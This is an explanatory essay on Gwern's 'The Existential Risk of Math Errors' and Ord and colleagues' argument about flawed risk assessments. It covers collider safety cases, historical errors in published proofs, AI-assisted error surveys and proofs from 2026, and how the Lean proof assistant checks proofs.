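# Gwern's "The Existential Risk of Math Errors" and how far proofs can be trusted

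## How a hidden flaw can outweigh a very small stated risk

*The Existential Risk of Math Errors* is an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen about how often mathematical proofs are wrong and what follows for claims about very rare disasters. Gwern posted it to the discussion site Hacker News in October 2013 under an earlier title, *The Existential Risk of Mathematical Error* (gwern, 2013), and the current text cites work from as late as 2023. Any error rate above zero limits how sure people can be that an event is extremely unlikely, including some events that could end humanity. On admittedly anecdotal evidence, Gwern concludes that serious errors in accepted proofs are common but that the theorems mostly turn out to be true: "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right." Gwern calls a wrong proof of a true theorem a type I error and an accepted proof of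 a false theorem a type II error, and worries mainly about the second.

A proof shows that a mathematical statement is true. Most proofs mix prose with formulas and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof spells out every step in a precise logical language so that a computer can check it. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, wants a new area of mathematics devoted to this work because he fears that many accepted proofs are wrong, according to Slashdot's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, a repost of a Motherboard report. Gwern uses the words "formal mathematical proof" in the essay's opening question, but nearly all its cases are informal proofs.

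The link between errors in proofs and the end of the world comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about scientific risk reports. All three worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

### The missing term

Suppose a panel of experts reports that the probability of a possible catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should simply adopt that number, because it is the probability if the experts' argument is sound, and they may have made a mistake.

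Write X for the catastrophe, A for the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A for argument failure, the event that a flaw in the argument removes its support for the conclusion. Either A or ¬A holds, never both, so the catastrophe can happen in two ways that do not overlap:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this rule to each term gives the paper's central formula:

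P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The panel has supplied only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. It can support some parts of its case more securely, for instance by proving the same sub-claim in two ways, but no argument can fully allow for its own failure, because that would take a further argument about the first. Likewise, a panel that declares a disaster impossible has shown only that P(X|A) is zero, and P(X) could still be above zero.

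In Ord and colleagues' worked example the argument looks very solid, so they put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. They also suppose that the catastrophe is very unlikely even if the argument fails, and set that probability at one in a thousand too. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be roughly a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. Nor would a more impressive report help much. Had the panel arrived at one in a trillion, the total would still be one in a million, because the second term does not shrink when the panel adds zeros to its own estimate.

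The correction matters only when the stated probability is extreme. An extra 0.001 percentage points barely changes a 10% risk but doubles a risk of 0.001%. The stakes also have to be large. An additional one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, calls the same two quantities the internal and external confidence levels. The internal level is the probability that an argument assigns to an event, and the external level is the probability a person should assign after allowing for flaws in the argument.

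Ord and colleagues base the one-in-a-thousand figure on retractions. In MEDLINE, a database of biomedical articles, the raw retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat such a rate as a lower bound on serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They concede, however, that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than biomedicine. The retraction data make one in a thousand a reasonable guess for a journal article, but they are weak evidence about a physics safety report and weaker still about a theorem.

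### Theory, model and calculation

A more careful estimate has to account for the different places where an argument can fail. Ord and colleagues name three. The theory is the general background knowledge, the model is the application of that theory to the case at hand, and the calculation is the process of getting a number from the model. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits the Earth, an astronomer might take Newtonian mechanics as the theory. The model would consist of the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies, plus decisions about what to leave out, such as the other planets. A theory or model only has to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question, rather than exactly true. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but far too inaccurate for electron orbitals.

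With T, M and C for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, the probability that the whole argument holds is

P(T, M, C) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The last factor, the probability that the calculation is correct, is independent of the others because arithmetic is right or wrong regardless of the physics behind it. The probability that the model is adequate depends on whether the theory is sound, since a model built on a bad theory is unlikely to be adequate.

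All three kinds of failure have happened. The paper's example of a flawed model is Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on 1 March 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They were expert physicists who understood the relevant theory and knew the stakes were high, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, which contributed most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

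Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth illustrates a failure of theory. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the conduction of heat, but nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which supplies additional heat. A physicist who left out radioactivity today would have a bad model. Kelvin's error came from a gap in physics itself, so checking his work against the accepted theory could not have exposed it.

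The calculation itself can be wrong. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because Lockheed Martin software used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues found no reliable statistics on such errors in risk assessments, so they looked at hospitals, where studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but their error rate is unlikely to be many orders of magnitude lower, and the paper uses one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess. Software can also introduce errors. A standard search routine in the Java libraries for nine years had a bug that appeared only on very large lists.

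A mathematical proof protects only the last of the three factors. Gwern quotes a story that shows how little this can help. A physicist asked the mathematician Richard Hamming to check a calculation of the probability that a test bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming said the arithmetic seemed correct, but he could not vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen because no experiment had reached the energies needed. The physicist replied that he had wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. For the same reason, MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* presents proofs about AI systems as adding confidence, not as a guarantee.

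### The collider case

The paper's main test case is the safety of particle colliders. Physicists had hypothesised that strange matter, which contains a third type of quark in addition to the two in ordinary matter, might be more stable than ordinary matter. In that case, if a collider produced a negatively charged strangelet (a small clump of strange matter), the strangelet might attract atomic nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth was strange matter.

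The standard reassurance is that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for a very long time, and the Moon is still there. The comparison is imperfect because debris from a cosmic ray striking the Moon flies off at high speed and has little chance to interact, while two beams meeting head-on in a collider can leave slow debris behind. An influential 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from those collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. The observed rate of supernovae then limits how many dangerous strangelets there can be. The analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

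Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this reasoning. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a modelling or calculation error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the published bound, and they say it would easily overshadow the bound. However, a flaw would not necessarily lead to disaster. If the chance of disaster given a flaw were about one in 1.5 million, the risk from flaws would equal the published bound. If that chance is higher, flaws account for more of the total risk than the published figure does.

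The safety argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because all observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even in a universe where planets are often destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10⁻¹² per year. The reassuring conclusion survived the correction, and Gwern reports the same pattern in mathematics. This is a single case, though, and the correction relies on reasoning about observers and on a complex model of how planets form, either of which could also be wrong.

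The safety case for black holes changed repeatedly. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces its history from a lawyer's point of view. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, could. In a 2003 report, CERN answered that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned a new analysis, which appeared in 2008. Johnson sees this sequence as a possible sign that the conclusion was chosen before the research was done, but adds that none of it shows the collider is dangerous.

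For the LHC, Ord and colleagues use their formula to ask what values the unknown terms would need for the risk to be acceptable. By their population figure, the destruction of the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people. If society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, P(X) must stay below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The product P(X|¬A) P(¬A) is only part of P(X), so it must stay below that limit too. If just one such argument in 10,000 contains a serious error, P(X|¬A) must be below 0.15%.

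The paper calls these numbers purely illustrative, but reports finding no plausible combination that meets the limit without substantial further argument. Yet if P(X|¬A) is one in a thousand, as in the paper's opening example, and P(¬A) is 1 in 10,000, the result is 650 expected deaths, which meets the limit. If P(¬A) is also one in a thousand, as in that example, the result is 6,500, which does not. Whether the limit is met therefore depends on a factor of ten in a number that nobody has measured. This supports the paper's request for more analysis better than it supports alarm about the machine.

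### Adding a second argument

Even if every argument may fail, a second argument can help. As long as it can hold when the first fails, the chance that both fail is smaller than the chance that the first does. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

Ord and colleagues praise the 2008 black hole analysis, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, for being built in this way. Several different physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. If they don't, they would still be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and the cosmic ray evidence would miss them only if they did. If they did lose it, then under some assumptions about gravity a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. Under the other assumptions, white dwarfs and neutron stars would die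 far sooner than astronomers observe.

The value of such layers depends on their independence, which people tend to overrate. Gwern quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales, who recounts a story from Richard Feynman. Two teams spent two years calculating the magnetic moment of the electron and got the same value, which experiment then contradicted. The cause was an arithmetic mistake, and the two calculations had been less independent than people believed. At CERN, one of the LHC's magnet units exploded in a 2007 test because its designers had missed a simple balance of forces. Johnson notes that four engineering reviews had missed it too. All five members of the collider's safety assessment group came from CERN's own theory division.

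Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication, and a "red team" that tries to demonstrate the danger while a "blue team" attempts an objective assessment. They also want testable predictions. If a model of rare disasters also predicts how often smaller ones occur, comparing that prediction with the record can show that the model is bad.

### Objections

One objection is that this reasoning forbids everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that where no plausible mechanism exists, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This resolves the pencil case but doesn't settle how plausible a mechanism must be before the risks stop cancelling. Sandberg struggles with a similar problem in *My adventures in demonology*, which uses the risk of somebody summoning a demon as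 its test case. Any threshold below which people may ignore a risk will be vague, and prior probabilities are so hard to estimate that an absurd scenario can end up above it.

The argument also applies to itself, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and safety reports should be taken at face value. The estimate in the paper's opening example then becomes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. That is a tenth of the paper's own estimate but still a hundred times the panel's. A sceptic would have to be almost certain that the argument is wrong to arrive close to the panel's figure.

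P(X|¬A) is harder to estimate, because there seems to be no evidence for any particular number. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticized a similar use of unsupported numbers among longtermists, who give great weight to the far future when deciding what to do now. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad's post of December 2025, objects to answering criticism of a bold claim by giving it a "nontrivial" probability, say 1%, and then arguing that the stakes are large enough for even that probability to matter. The same argument could be made for a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever. There are countless such stories, and most of them exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. Thorstad would accept a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the carols.

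One of the targets was *Rule high stakes in, not out*, by Richard Yetter-Chappell, who replied in the comments that the 1% was illustrative. The post's point was that a small chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, unless some opposite possibility cancels it. Yetter-Chappell also found the carols far less credible than the claim at issue, that humanity is passing through a temporary period of high risk. Another commenter observed that the real dispute must be over how low the probability of that claim is, which the principle about expected value does not settle.

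Thorstad was not writing about Ord and colleagues, but the criticism partly applies to them. Learning that a safety argument has failed removes a reason for confidence without adding evidence of danger, so it returns a person to roughly what they would have believed without the argument. For strangelets, that starting point is a chain of hypotheses that must all be true for there to be a disaster: strange matter is the more stable form, the collider makes negatively charged clumps of it, and the clumps interact readily enough with ordinary matter to grow. One in a thousand may be far too high a probability for the whole chain. Ord and colleagues can answer that, for the LHC, they only compute a ceiling that P(X|¬A) must stay under, and ask whoever wants to run the machine to argue that it does. Thorstad puts the burden on whoever asserts the dramatic possibility. Neither rule gives a value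 for P(X|¬A). The formula shows that "one in a billion" cannot stand as the final estimate without some defence of the missing term, but it does not show that "one in a million" is right.

Gwern finds that flawed mathematical proofs often still reach true conclusions. If the same were true of risk assessments, P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster when the argument is flawed, would be low. Sandberg doubts this in a comment that Gwern quotes. He suspects that mathematicians' feel for truth doesn't extend beyond mathematics, and he sees no equivalent "nose for truth" in risk assessment.

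### Which way errors push

A last objection is that uncertainty cuts both ways, so a possible flaw could just as well mean that the catastrophe is less likely than the panel calculated. Rearranging the central formula shows when this is so:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

Allowing for a flaw in the argument raises the risk estimate if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument fails than when it is sound, and lowers the estimate if it is less likely. For a stated risk of 40%, either could happen. But a stated risk of one in a billion can hardly be any lower, so practically any value of P(X|¬A) will be higher. Ord and colleagues note that the effect reverses for stated probabilities close to one.

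Gwern seems to hold the opposite view, writing of existential risks that "an error will usually reduce the risk, not increase it." Gwern's reason is that harm has a maximum. Suppose somebody calculates that an asteroid will kill all of humanity. The death toll is the same if the asteroid is actually big enough to kill everyone twice over, but much lower if half of humanity would survive. So the only errors that matter are those that overstate the disaster.

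The two claims differ in that Gwern starts with a predicted harm that is already as large as it can be, so a correction can only lower it, while Ord and colleagues start with a stated probability that is already close to zero, so a correction can only raise it. Both corrections can apply to a report that gives a one in a billion chance of human extinction, but they need not be similar in size. If the probability rose to one in a million and the expected death toll halved, the expected loss would still be 500 times the one in the report.

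## Case histories and estimates of error in published mathematics

Nobody has measured how likely a disaster is once a safety argument has failed. Mathematics has at least some history to offer on the corresponding question, which is how often a theorem turns out to be false when its proof is flawed. A sound proof makes its theorem true, so every false theorem has a flawed proof behind it, and

P(theorem false) = P(proof flawed) × P(theorem false | proof flawed)

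Type I errors are wrong proofs of true theorems, and type II errors are accepted proofs of false ones. Both add to the share of flawed proofs, but only type II errors add to the share of false theorems. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all published proofs are flawed. If 1% of the flawed proofs have false conclusions, 0.5% of published theorems are false. If half of them do, 25% are. A reader could build on the first literature but hardly on the second, even though proofs are flawed equally often in both. Much of *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* is an attempt to judge from anecdotes how errors divide between the two types.

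### Proofs that others could repair

The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota told a story about an edition of David Hilbert's collected papers that was prepared as a birthday present. Its editors found the papers full of errors, some of them serious, and hired Olga Taussky-Todd, a young unemployed mathematician, to correct them. Over three years she fixed everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, which holds that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Nobody could have repaired that paper, because the hypothesis can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory.

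The story is one man's recollection, and "without major changes" allows for minor ones. A theorem that needs an extra condition is false as printed. Early calculus, another of Gwern's type I cases, fits the category only if such corrections are allowed. Its inventors treated infinitesimals sometimes as zero and sometimes as very small non-zero numbers. Later mathematicians replaced this with a coherent approach and recovered the old results, though Gwern adds that some needed important qualifications. A historian can reasonably call these true theorems with bad proofs, but an engineer who had applied one in a case that the missing condition rules out would disagree.

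In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found the flaw. Kempe's method sometimes had to swap colours along two chains of regions at once, and Heawood drew a map on which the two swaps interfere. The theorem was first proved in 1976, with the help of a computer. Finding a flaw in a proof does not settle whether the theorem is true, so for the 86 years after Heawood's discovery nobody could say whether Kempe had made a type I or a type II error.

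### False theorems and false assumptions

Hilbert's 21st problem is about linear differential equations in a complex variable. Following a solution around a point where the equation breaks down can change the solution, and the equation's monodromy group records all these changes. Hilbert asked whether a suitably well-behaved equation exists for every monodromy group. Josip Plemelj answered yes in 1908, and his colleagues accepted the proof. He still believed it when he died in 1967, but Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989.

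Plemelj's theorem is a type II error in the full sense, and it stood for 81 years. Mathematicians can also build on a false theorem without exposing it. Gwern quotes Thomas Hales on a theorem that Waraskiewicz published in 1937 and Choquet generalised in 1944, before Bing found a counterexample in 1948.

Hales also warns that calculations and enumerations are especially prone to error. In 1848 Jakob Steiner counted 7,776 conics (curves such as ellipses) that touch five given ones, but the right number is 3,264. In 1895 Daublebsky listed 228 ways to arrange 12 points and 12 lines so that each point lies on three lines and each line passes through three points. He missed one, which was found in 1990. An error in a count usually changes the answer, whereas a claim that something exists can still be true if its proof contains an error. Risk reports also end in a number, so in this respect they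 are more like Steiner's count than Kempe's theorem.

Gwern's most dramatic case of type II error comes from topology. A manifold is a shape that looks like ordinary space close up, such as the surface of a ball or a doughnut. Topologists can sometimes turn one manifold into another by "surgery", which means cutting out a piece and sewing in a different one. In 1960 Michel Kervaire defined a number for manifolds that are "framed", a technical restriction. The number is 0 if surgery can turn the manifold into some kind of sphere and 1 if it cannot. William Browder proved in 1969 that the value 1 can occur only in dimensions two less than a power of two: 2, 6, 14, 30, 62, 126, 254 and so on. By 1984 mathematicians had shown that it does occur in the first five.

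Many mathematicians expected the pattern of manifolds with Kervaire invariant one to continue in higher dimensions. According to the Simons Foundation's *Mathematicians Solve 45-Year-Old Kervaire Invariant Puzzle* (2009), researchers built a "cosmology" of conjectures on the pattern and used the name "Doomsday Hypothesis" for the possibility that it would fail. Victor Snaith published a book on the subject in 2009, warning in the preface that it might be about "things which do not exist." Within weeks, Michael Hopkins announced that he, Michael Hill and Douglas Ravenel had proved that no such manifolds exist in dimension 254 or above.

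That left dimension 126, which *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* still describes as a mystery. Lin, Wang and Xu (2024), in *On the Last Kervaire Invariant Problem*, proved that the manifolds exist there. According to Quanta Magazine's *Dimension 126 Contains Strangely Twisted Shapes, Mathematicians Prove* (2025), Browder had tied the question to a single entry in an enormous table about mappings between spheres, and there were 105 ways later refinements of the table might remove that entry. Lin's computer program ruled out 101 of them, and the team spent another year on the last four. Extrapolating from the first five cases would therefore have been right for the sixth but wrong for all of the infinitely many after it.

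This case is less clear-cut than Plemelj's, however, because a type II error needs an accepted proof and nobody had one. Hill told Plus Magazine that the existence of these manifolds was "the dominant view in the community" and that most people in the field had tried to prove it. Snaith's preface also shows that the experts knew this was an assumption. A theorem of the form "if these manifolds exist, then …" remains true when they don't, though it becomes useless. Topologists lost a good deal of work in 2009, but the episode is better evidence about the reliability of their intuition than about that of their proofs.

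### Two conjectures settled in 2026

The essay cites the Jacobian conjecture as a problem notorious for false proofs. It concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to turn a list of n numbers into n new numbers. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it scales volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can then undo it everywhere.

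According to a comment that Gwern quotes, mathematicians treated the two-variable version of the Jacobian conjecture as a theorem after Ott-Heinrich Keller claimed a proof in 1939. Yang (2026), in *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution*, instead says that Keller posed the problem as a question and that Ludwig Kraus had already tried to prove it in 1884, with a flaw in the last step. Wrong proofs continued to appear, with three to five posted online each year according to the same comment.

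In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out. With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, the map is

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The Jacobian determinant of F is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that F has an inverse. But F sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), and no inverse could send that point back to all three. A reader can check this by hand, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it by computer within days. Adding variables that F leaves unchanged gives a counterexample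 in every higher dimension, and *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs families of other examples.

The conjecture is easy to prove in one variable. The two-variable version, which is the one in Gwern's essay, was still open in October 2026, according to Yang. The many false proofs of that version are therefore like Kempe's before 1976, flawed arguments for a statement that could still turn out to be true. Any argument that would have worked in all dimensions must have been wrong, because the conjecture is false in general. Nobody found a counterexample for 87 years after Keller's paper, but this turned out to be weak evidence for the conjecture. Tao notes that the counterexample is quick to check but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

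The other conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, turned out to be true, as mathematicians expected. It concerns where the zeros of a certain function lie, and much of what is known about the distribution of prime numbers depends on it. Gwern warned that if it or P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check) turned out to be false, entire textbook chapters would disappear, and past estimates of error in mathematics would prove much too low. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had made with Claude, as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, so the chapters that depend on the hypothesis will not have to be removed.

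On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written in ordinary mathematical prose (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems with it. If they are right and the problems are serious, Masullo had a flawed proof of a true theorem, though nobody had accepted the proof.

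### How often proofs are wrong

Estimates of the error rate range from about 1% to 50%, and most are personal impressions. Ralph Boas edited *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes reviews of new papers. According to Richard Hamming, Boas said that most of the new results were true but that "the corresponding proofs are perhaps half the time plain wrong." Few people can have seen more papers than Boas, but he was not reporting a count, and the remark is second-hand.

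The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in 1993 that as many as a third of papers in mathematical journals contain mistakes, meaning incorrect theorems and proofs, not just minor errors. He called his evidence anecdotal and said most of it came from one mathematician, George Bergman. A mathematician friend of Anders Sandberg estimated that 1% or less of papers are badly flawed, which Gwern finds a little too optimistic. Boas was talking about proofs and Lamport about papers, so Lamport would count a long paper as mistaken even if only one of its many proofs was wrong. Different standards for what counts as a serious flaw could explain much of the remaining difference between the estimates.

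In *From Euler to Today* (2025), Igor Rivin, a mathematician at Temple University, tried to count errors in mathematics papers rather than rely on impressions. He used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude to build a system that reviews papers from the preprint server arXiv. In the examples he prints, the system produces its own proof of a paper's result, compares the two proofs and gives a verdict such as "paper wrong, model correct", "both wrong" or "paper incomplete". It flagged errors in 11.4% of 20,666 papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% of 23,761 on numerical analysis and 6.1% of 3,720 on category theory. The lowest and highest rates came from smaller samples, with 3.6% of 446 papers on geometric topology and 13.6% of 403 on the history of mathematics and general topics.

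Rivin's figures are inconsistent. He gives the total as over 37,000 papers in one place and over 65,000 in another, while the fields in his table add up to 48,996. He also gives category theory error rates of both 0% and 6.1%. More seriously, he reports no human check of a sample of the verdicts, and so no rate of false alarms. His examples suggest that there were some. Of the seven papers by Leonhard Euler on his list of errors, four carry the verdict "both wrong", which means the model failed at the same task. In one of these, the system's objection to Euler uses a series whose exponents are 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and describes the gaps between them as unbounded, although they alternate between 1 and 2.

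If p is the true share of flawed papers, s the share of those that the system catches, and f the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Rivin's system flagged about 10% of the papers in the whole table. It would flag that many if no papers had errors and it wrongly flagged one in ten, or if a fifth of papers were flawed and it caught half of them with no false alarms. Without knowing the share of flawed papers it catches (s) and the share of sound papers it wrongly flags (f), we can't use the 10% to set even a lower limit on the true error rate.

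The differences between fields are hard to interpret for the same reason. Rivin himself suggests that results in category theory may be easier to analyze automatically. The error rates also depend on how gaps are treated. In category theory, 29% of verdicts were "incomplete" and Rivin counts only 6.1% as errors, yet one of Euler's seven papers is on the list only for being incomplete. Preprints also include work that no referee has seen, so even a perfect scan would not give the error rate of journals. We can't yet tell from Rivin's figures whether Boas or Sandberg's friend was closer.

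### Why theorems outlive their proofs

These figures estimate the share of proofs that are flawed. Gwern's more surprising claim is that most theorems with flawed proofs turn out to be true. Gwern does not know why, but offers several guesses. Mathematicians may have a trained sense for what is true, as chess players do for good moves. They may unconsciously work out a correct proof and then write it down badly. Or they may stick to the kinds of problem on which their intuition happens to work.

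A mathematician's intuition that a theorem is true can rest on evidence. Gwern reproduces a comment in which Terence Tao lists reasons to believe an unproved conjecture: it holds in special cases that are hard to prove, analogous statements are true, and attempts to disprove it run into interesting obstacles. The first ten trillion zeros of the Riemann zeta function all fit the Riemann hypothesis, but Tao called that only mild support, since the pattern might break down much further out. He found the data on how the zeros are spaced quite convincing, but as evidence for a different conjecture, which is about that spacing. An author who already has good evidence of this sort will often be right about the theorem even if the written proof fails.

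Expert belief on its own has a mixed record. Experts were right about the Riemann hypothesis and wrong about the Kervaire manifolds. Several of Hilbert's predictions about his famous list of problems failed. He expected a proof that arithmetic is consistent and a general method for solving equations in whole numbers, and neither is possible in the form he wanted. His published theorems held up much better than his forecasts, so the process of turning a hunch into a published theorem must remove many of the false ones.

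Lamport and Martín Abadi rewrote the proofs in one of their joint papers in a strict step-by-step style and found serious mistakes in almost every one, though the theorems were all correct. In their next project they applied the same method to new conjectures, straight from the blackboard. Sketches that would have made convincing proofs repeatedly turned out to support false statements. The people and the method were the same in both projects, but only the theorems in the first had already been through the ordinary process of writing a paper. The sample is small and comes from one corner of computer science, but it is perhaps the most useful evidence in the essay, because Lamport was checking everything instead of waiting for errors to surface.

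Some results also survive because mathematicians repair their errors. Rota once showed a draft to a colleague, who found something wrong with every statement and then corrected them all so that the paper could appear. After publication, other mathematicians use a theorem and may notice if it leads to absurd results. Vaughan Jones compared this to debugging, where programmers trust a program because its output is consistent, not because they have proved it correct. This check depends on how much use a theorem gets, and it can still miss errors, as when Choquet generalised a false theorem.

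Sandberg doubts that mathematicians' intuition carries over to risk assessment. He and his friends also agreed that even logic, geometry and calculus differ in how "brittle" they are. If so, a survival rate from one branch of mathematics may be a poor guide to another. Risk analysts also get less feedback than mathematicians. A mathematician with a bad hunch will often meet a counterexample and learn from it, but an analyst who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion when it is really one in a million will almost certainly never discover the error.

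The anecdotes include only errors that somebody noticed, and some types of error are easier to notice than others. A single counterexample can disprove a false theorem, but a wrong proof of a true theorem (a type I error) is found only if somebody reads it closely. Isaac Newton gave two proofs of one result in probability, and readers missed for more than 250 years that the second was wrong. This suggests that type I errors are even more common than the anecdotes indicate, and that Gwern's ratio would be too low. But the anecdotes may also undercount false theorems, since a repairable proof makes a better story than an abandoned one. People also look for counterexamples mainly to theorems they care about, so a false theorem in a paper that nobody uses can go unnoticed indefinitely.

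A random sample of published theorems would avoid this problem if someone determined, for each one, whether the proof works and whether the theorem is true. Rivin had enough papers for such a study, and his system constructed some explicit counterexamples, but he does not report how many of the flagged papers had a false theorem and how many had only a bad proof.

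## What computer-checked proofs reveal about error

Until recently, auditing a random sample of theorems was impractical because thoroughly checking one hard proof could take experts years. Proof assistants can check proofs much more strictly than any referee, and in 2026 AI made this checking fast. Formalisers have found many errors in human proofs. Cases from 2026 also show how a claim can be wrong even though a computer has accepted its proof.

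### How a proof assistant reaches a verdict

To check a theorem in Lean, a person first writes its statement in code. This statement is the specification, and it relies on definitions, many of which come from a large shared library called Mathlib. People and AI models then write the proof, almost always as short instructions that a component called the elaborator expands into a complete proof. The kernel checks this proof and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by the rules of Lean's logic.

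An accepted proof can still rest on assumptions, so the last step is to have Lean list the axioms the proof uses. Three are standard. One treats logically equivalent statements as equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as the same. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for unwritten proofs. If "sorry" is on the list, the proof is incomplete, and if an unfamiliar axiom is there, the proof depends on an extra assumption.

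Most of this software doesn't have to be reliable. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design". A fault in the elaborator may produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it. The kernel should also keep wrong proofs out of Mathlib, but it can't keep out wrong definitions, because it can't check whether a definition matches what people meant. A reader therefore has to trust the specification, the axioms, the kernel and the computer that runs it, but not whoever wrote the proof.

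### Formalisation as an audit of human proofs

Under the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. Thomas Hales had proved it with extensive computer calculations, which caused difficulties in peer review, so he launched a project to formalise the proof. The project took about 20 work-years and produced some 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The conjecture survived, but the project corrected hundreds of small errors and led to one major correction, as Jeremy Avigad (2023) reports in *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*.

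Avigad gives other examples. While trying to formalise a result by Vladimir Shchur in hyperbolic geometry, Sébastien Gouëzel found an error that took real work to repair. Fields medalist Peter Scholze was unsure about part of the proof of a foundational theorem of his own and challenged others to formalise it. Within half a year a team had verified the part that worried him, and it completed the challenge in July 2022. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes the corrections to the proof as minor. Scholze admitted that when he set the challenge he had not understood why the argument worked. This fits Gwern's suggestion that mathematicians can be right about a theorem without fully understanding its proof.

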